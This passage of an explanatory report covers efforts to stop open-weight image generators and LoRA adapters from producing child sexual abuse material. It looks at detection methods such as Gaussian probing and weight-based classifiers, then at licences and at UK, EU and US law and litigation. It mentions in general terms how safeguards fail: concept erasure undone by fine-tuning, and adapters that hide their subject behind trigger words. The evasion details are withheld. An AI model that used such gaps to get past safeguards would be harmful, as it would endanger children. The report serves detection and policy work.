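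Civitai has more control when it runs the models itself. The image generator on its website uses a form of concept erasure to prevent CSAM. Visitors cannot retrain a model that stays on Civitai's servers, so the erasure does not have to withstand fine-tuning. This erasure does not affect models that people download and run at home.

Developers can also withdraw their own releases. In August 2024 Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its Hugging Face page without a public explanation. Other users soon uploaded a copy to the same site under a different name, labelled as a mirror of the original. The removal broke some links and inconvenienced people who wanted the official version, but it hardly affected people who just wanted the model.

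### Voluntary commitments

In April 2024 Stability AI and Civitai joined larger companies such as Google and OpenAI in adopting Safety by Design, a set of commitments that Thorn and All Tech Is Human had drawn up to keep image generators from producing CSAM. The commitments cover every stage from choosing training data to handling harmful uploads on hosting sites. Thorn publishes progress reports on some of the participants.

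The documents also list technical measures and the participants' progress on them. Suriyakumar and colleagues mention three of these: filtering training data, erasing concepts, and measuring what a model can do from its internal representations, without prompting it. The first two have the weaknesses described in earlier sections. The third was still an open research problem when the companies signed.

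These commitments apply to organisations with a reputation to protect. The anonymous people who make and share abusive adapters have not signed them, so a hosting site that wants to keep its commitment has to find their files among all the others. Civitai has reported that its users train hundreds of thousands of new adapters in a single month.

### Auditing an adapter without making a picture

Testers usually find out what a model can do by prompting it and looking at the results. Doing this for CSAM would be a crime in the United States, whatever the tester's motive. Perceptual hashes don't help either, because an adapter contains no pictures to compare with a database.

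Suriyakumar and colleagues, from MIT, Boston University and Thorn, developed Gaussian probing, a method that does not generate anything. It relies on the idea that an adapter trained on a certain kind of picture changes how the model processes any input, even random noise. Vinith Suriyakumar also led the 2024 study of how erased concepts return after fine-tuning.

The auditor loads an adapter into its base model, gives the model random noise with no prompt, and runs the denoising loop. At each step the software records the activations, the numbers that one of the network's inner layers passes on to the next. It averages these over all the steps, then repeats the process with fresh noise and averages again:

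$$\Phi(\Delta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H^{(t)}(\Delta;\nu_j)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the adapter, $\nu_j$ is one of $m$ noise samples, $T$ is the number of steps, and $H^{(t)}$ is the list of activations at step $t$. The decoder never runs, so no viewable picture ever exists.

Suppose the layer has only two activations and the loop only two steps. If the first noise sample gives (0.2, 0.9) and then (0.4, 0.7), its average is (0.3, 0.8). If a second sample averages (0.5, 0.6), the adapter's fingerprint is the average of the two results, (0.4, 0.7). A real fingerprint is much longer, but it has the same length for every adapter on a given base model, whatever the adapter's size. The researchers then train a simple classifier on the fingerprints of adapters whose purpose is already known and use it to classify new ones.

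The test is deliberately limited to whether someone trained an adapter directly on a certain category of picture. An adapter that passes could still contribute to abuse if a user combined it with another adapter or merged it into a different model.

### Avoiding shortcuts

A classifier meant to detect adapters for adult content could learn to recognise large adapters instead, because adult adapters on Civitai tend to be larger than harmless ones. In the researchers' sample of Stable Diffusion XL adapters, the median rank was 64 for adult content and 32 for the rest. A classifier that relied on size would fail as soon as people changed how they made adapters.

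To check for this, the researchers compared Gaussian probing with a classifier that looked at a compressed version of the weights. They measured both with AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen adult adapter higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Both methods scored about 0.92 on ordinary adapters. The researchers then removed the differences in size from the test adapters without changing what the adapters did. The weight-based classifier fell to 0.83, while Gaussian probing rose slightly to 0.94.

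The researchers also trained about 1,000 adapters on harmless pictures and 1,000 on pornography, and the results support the same conclusion. On two of the three base models, Gaussian probing could distinguish harmless adapters from pornographic ones but could barely tell two harmless datasets apart. The weight-based classifier could distinguish almost any two datasets, which suggests that it recognised where the pictures came from as well as what they showed. As a result, it sometimes scored higher on datasets it had not seen.

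### The test on CSAM adapters

The researchers then tested the method on real CSAM adapters, which stayed with organisations authorised to hold them. There were 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for Stable Diffusion XL and 74 for a version of Flux. The researchers compared these with about 1,000 adapters from Civitai, some harmless and some for adult content.

Gaussian probing identified all 126 CSAM adapters. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of harmless adapters on the two Stable Diffusion models and 4.2% on Flux. The higher rate on Flux may be partly because security and computing limits allowed only four noise samples per adapter instead of 512. The method also flagged a few percent of the adult adapters, but the researchers note that some of these flags may have been correct, since nobody knows whether the adapters' makers had used abuse material.

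Zewe, in *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, MIT's announcement of the work, calls the method "100 percent accurate" at identifying such models. More precisely, its recall was 100% on this sample, and the false alarms are a separate matter. The sample was also small. If a method misses a share $p$ of CSAM adapters, its chance of catching all $n$ in a test is

$$(1-p)^n$$

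A method that misses 15% of adapters would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 18, and one that misses 4% would have about the same chance of catching all 74. The true miss rate could therefore be well above zero, particularly for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and it is even more uncertain if several of the adapters came from the same makers. The researchers present the result as evidence that the two kinds of adapter can be separated, and do not claim that detection would be nearly perfect on a working platform.

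False alarms would be the greater practical problem. Suppose a site receives 100,000 adapters, of which 100 are for CSAM. With a false positive rate of 1%, the audit would flag those 100 and 999 others. At Flux's rate of 4.2%, it would flag about 4,200 others. Moderators can check most illegal content by looking at it, but they cannot lawfully generate images to check these adapters. The site would have to rely on the adapter's description, its uploader's history, or an organisation with legal authority to investigate. It could also remove everything the audit flagged, but at these rates more than nine in ten of the removed adapters would be unrelated to CSAM.

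Suriyakumar and colleagues also caution that someone has to decide which capabilities are unacceptable before an audit can look for them, and that without clear policies and human oversight, automatic screening could drift towards censorship. The tool that finds CSAM adapters can also find adapters for legal pornography, and the researchers suggest that sites use it to correct their adult-content labels.

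Outsiders also cannot repeat the central experiment. The researchers withheld the adapters' names, source and verification method to avoid helping people find them. This is a good reason, but readers have to trust that the adapters are labelled correctly. Thorn, which sells detection software, helped to develop the method. The team asks anyone who finds a way around the method to report it privately, so that the team can fix the weakness before it is published.

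### Reading the weights directly

Gaussian probing still requires a graphics processor and a working copy of the base model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tried to avoid needing either by using only the numbers in the adapter file, as described in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026).

A LoRA adapter adds a matrix $\Delta W = BA$ to each layer it changes. In the simplest case, this matrix does one thing: it recognises a cue in its input and adds something to its output. Africa and colleagues write this as

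$$\Delta W = \gamma\, w\, a^{\top}$$

where $a$ is the cue, $w$ is the direction the adapter adds, and $\gamma$ is how strongly it does so. If $w$ is (0.6, 0.8), $a$ is (1, 0) and $\gamma$ is 2, the matrix is

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & 0 \\ 1.6 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first column points in the direction (0.6, 0.8) for any positive $\gamma$. A real adapter combines many directions, and a standard calculation called singular value decomposition finds the strongest. The researchers extracted this direction from each relevant layer, joined the results into one long vector, and trained a simple classifier on that.

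They tested the method only on harmless substitutes. For the most important test, they trained 300 adapters on computer-generated faces of children, teenagers or adults. The classifier distinguished the three groups with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.967 for Gaussian probing. On a broader set of 957 adapters, which also covered subjects such as birds and textures, Gaussian probing scored slightly higher, at 0.986 against 0.976. Combining the two methods worked better than either alone, so a site with enough computing power would have reason to use both.

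The classifier also never confidently assigned an age group to any of 627 adapters trained on things other than faces. It still recognised most adapters trained on images of children when their makers had hidden the subject behind a trigger word so that ordinary prompts would not reveal it.

The implications of these results for CSAM are less clear. The classifier recognises adapters trained on children's faces, but many of those are innocent, such as one a parent has made from family photographs. Telling them apart from abusive adapters would require detecting the combination of children and sexual content, which the institute did not test. Africa and colleagues acknowledge that the method might not work on real CSAM adapters. They also found two moderately effective ways to evade the classifier, and withheld the details.

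Hosting sites have good reason to inspect an adapter's weights, because uploaders can write whatever they like in a description. In the study's survey of 63,288 adapters on a large hosting site, only 21% came with a detailed record of their training. About 69% of the adapters whose base model was known were for Flux. If that is typical, a site using Gaussian probing would mostly be checking adapters for the model on which the method raised the most false alarms.

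An audit can only examine files that someone submits. It could stop a careless or opportunistic uploader on a public site, but members of the closed forums in Europol's account don't need to upload anything there. Police could still use either method on an adapter from a seized computer, where there may be no description or pictures to show its purpose.

### What the licences forbid

Every official version of Stable Diffusion comes with a licence that restricts its use. CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, the licence for the first versions, has an appendix of forbidden purposes, including exploiting or harming minors. Anyone who distributes a modified version has to pass on the same restrictions. The licence also requires users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the model, but many people stayed with version 1.

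Stability AI covers version 3 and later with its own licence and an acceptable use policy. In July 2025 it extended that policy to prohibit sexually explicit content, including legal, consensual adult content.

A licence is useful against a business. A company that sells an undressing application built on Stable Diffusion has an address and perhaps an app store listing, and Stability AI could demand that it stop. Enforcement against a private individual is harder because Stability AI receives no information from a self-hosted model, so it would have to discover the violation and find out who committed it. For CSAM, the licence adds little deterrence in any case, since someone willing to risk prison is unlikely to worry about breach of contract.

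### The British offence of possessing a generator

Most criminal laws on abuse imagery apply to pictures. In Britain it was already illegal to make, possess or share AI-generated CSAM, but the government believed the adapters and models built to produce it were legal. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* closes this gap with an offence of making, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a "CSA image-generator", with a maximum sentence of five years.

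The Act defines this as a thing "made or adapted for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of, CSA images". A "thing" can be a program, a file or an online service, so the definition includes an adapter that is useless without a base model. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, these images include drawings and cartoons as well as realistic pictures. The Scottish version covers only photographs and pictures that look like them.

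This is the only control described here that applies directly to a file on a home computer. Prosecutors would not need to find any pictures. The accused has a defence if someone sent them the file without being asked and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time, or if they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was.

Ordinary Stable Diffusion does not seem to meet the definition, since nobody made it for this purpose. The government says in its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at people who optimise models to produce CSAM. Models between these extremes are harder to classify. For example, someone might train a model on adult pornography, and another user might find that it can also produce abuse material. Courts will have to decide how much the maker's purpose counts and what evidence of it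 they need. An audit could help show what an adapter was trained on, but given the error rates reported so far, it would hardly be enough for a conviction on its own.

The Act exempts a hosting site from the offence if it stores a user's file without knowing what it is and removes it promptly once it knows. This protects sites that act on complaints, but it may also discourage sites from auditing uploads, because a site that does so could have to defend every flag it ignored. The Act does not settle whether a classifier's score counts as knowledge.

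The Act received Royal Assent on April 29, 2026, but DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing for police forces, notes that only certain provisions came into force on June 29. The image-generator offence was still not in force in late August, when the official text marked it as prospective.

Even then, police will have to find the files. The Act lets border officers make travellers unlock a phone or laptop that the officers reasonably suspect contains abuse material. A scan then takes about 15 seconds, but it compares files only with a database of known images, so it would miss a newly generated picture and the adapter that produced it. Most cases against self-hosted users will probably still begin when someone shares a picture, buys a model or comes to police attention for another reason.

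Two further offences in the Act cover people who assist the user. One extends an existing ban on child abuse manuals to guides for making AI-generated CSAM. The other carries up to ten years in prison and applies to anyone who runs, maintains or moderates an online service intending to facilitate child sexual abuse, so a forum moderator could commit it without running a model. Both were also still marked as prospective in August.

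For adult victims, section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates a separate offence of making or supplying "purported intimate image generators". The offence is aimed at the supply of undressing tools and, unlike the CSAM offence, does not cover possession alone.

### Permission to test

The British law that forbids CSAM also prevented developers from checking whether their models could produce it. The government announced a solution in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), and a Home Office minister gave more detail in Hanson (2025), *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*. The law now allows ministers to authorise suitable organisations to test models for CSAM, extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images without committing an offence.

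Authorised testers could examine what a model produces, which Suriyakumar and colleagues could not do. A developer could then find a weakness before releasing the weights, while it can still correct every copy. As the government describes it, the power permits testing but does not require it. Careful developers are the most likely to volunteer, and testing does not address adapters that other people make later.

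The United States has no such protection at the federal level, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. An American company could break the law by testing its own model too thoroughly, so testing methods that generate no images are especially useful there.

### The European Union

The EU has added a ban to its AI Act that covers AI-generated intimate imagery and CSAM, the National Law Review reported in July. The ban applies from December 2, 2026. The AI Act regulates those who supply AI systems or use them professionally. Its highest fines are 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The Act generally exempts systems released under free and open-source licences, but the exemption does not cover prohibited practices.

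The ban could therefore affect undressing applications, including those built on open-weight models, and the companies behind them. It will affect private users much less, because the AI Act places no obligations on people who use a system for purely personal, non-professional purposes and leaves them to criminal law.

Each EU member state has its own criminal law, within limits set by a 2011 directive on child sexual abuse. In February 2024 the European Commission proposed a revised directive that would explicitly cover AI-generated material. In June 2025 the European Parliament also called for criminal penalties for AI systems designed or adapted primarily for these crimes, much like the British offence. EU institutions must agree on a text and member states must write it into national law before it takes effect, so users in different countries may face different rules for years.

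### American law and the Anderegg case

The Take It Down Act, which became law in the United States in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated. Websites must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. As Challis (2026) notes in *AI is being used to abuse children*, the law covers publishing the images, not creating or storing them. It does not apply to someone who makes a fake nude picture of a colleague and never shares it. On its wording, the law also does not cover an adapter of that colleague, because an adapter is not itself an image.

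The US Constitution limits how far the government may go in punishing private possession. In 1969 the Supreme Court ruled that people may keep obscene material in their homes. In 1990 it allowed states to ban the possession of child pornography, largely because such material records the abuse of a real child. In 2002 it struck down a federal ban on computer-generated images that involved no real children, because the ban also covered material that was not obscene. Congress responded the following year by banning obscene depictions of minors, including drawings and computer-generated pictures.

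Prosecutors used that law in 2024 against Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man. They accuse him of using Stable Diffusion to make thousands of sexual images of children, and of sending some to a 15-year-old boy. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed the possession charge, reasoning that the 1969 ruling protected the private possession of obscene images that depict no real child. The judge let stand the charges of producing and distributing the images and of sending obscene material to a minor. The government appealed the dismissal.

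The decision is narrower than the right to possess AI-generated CSAM in private that Challis describes. It is one district judge's ruling, which other courts need not follow, and its reasoning does not extend to pictures of an identifiable child. It also gives little protection to someone who generates such images at home, because that person has produced them as well, and the production charge survived. It would most benefit people who keep images that someone else made.

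The case also shows that such prosecutions can begin with a platform's report. Running the model at home kept the alleged image-making out of any provider's view, but sending pictures over Instagram exposed them to one, and the company's report to NCMEC started the investigation.

### The suit against Stability AI

None of these laws addresses the developer of an ordinary, general-purpose model. A class action in California tests whether such a developer can be liable. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI, the company behind Grok, in early 2026. On July 14, they amended their complaint to add two plaintiffs and name Stability AI as a second defendant, according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026).

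The claims against Stability AI come from the three original plaintiffs. They allege that someone used an application on his phone to turn their photographs into CSAM, and that the application relied on Stability AI's image-generation tools. Lieff Cabraser, one of the law firms representing them, says the suit relies on trafficking law, state law and a federal law that lets victims of child sexual exploitation claim damages. The plaintiffs want money and a court order requiring better safeguards. They also want to represent everyone in the United States whose childhood photographs have been turned into sexual images with applications built on Stability AI's models.

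Their most specific allegation, about the training-data filter, is that Stability AI trained early models on a dataset known to contain CSAM, released a version with stronger restrictions, and then removed those restrictions from the next release because users did not like them. Their lawyer Annika Martin told reporters that the company knew how to prevent such use and "chose not to for profit". Stability AI replied that any suggestion that safety is not a top priority is "categorically wrong", and that it has implemented robust safeguards.

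Stable Diffusion 2.0 had a strict filter. Users protested, and version 2.1 followed within weeks with a much looser one. Michigan Public cites a study, not yet peer-reviewed, which found that version 2 was much less popular than the models before and after it, and that a later model produced a higher proportion of explicit content.

The company's motive is in dispute. At the time, Stability AI blamed the strict filter for the model's poor pictures of people. Both explanations could be true, since a model that draws people badly will also be unpopular. Version 2's new text encoder gave users another reason to dislike it, so its unpopularity does not show that they wanted explicit pictures. Internal messages from late 2022 would be better evidence than anything published so far.

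The plaintiffs may also have to connect the filter to their own injury. If the application used a version 1 model, which had no comparable filter, loosening the filter later could not have contributed to that injury, although the claim about the original training data would remain. If it used a later model, Stability AI can argue that somebody else modified the model and built the application. The plaintiffs can answer that Stability AI published the weights knowing that people would do this.

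The allegations against Stability AI were untested when the plaintiffs filed the amended complaint. If the suit succeeds, the court could award damages and influence what the company releases next, and other developers would have to consider the same risk before publishing weights.
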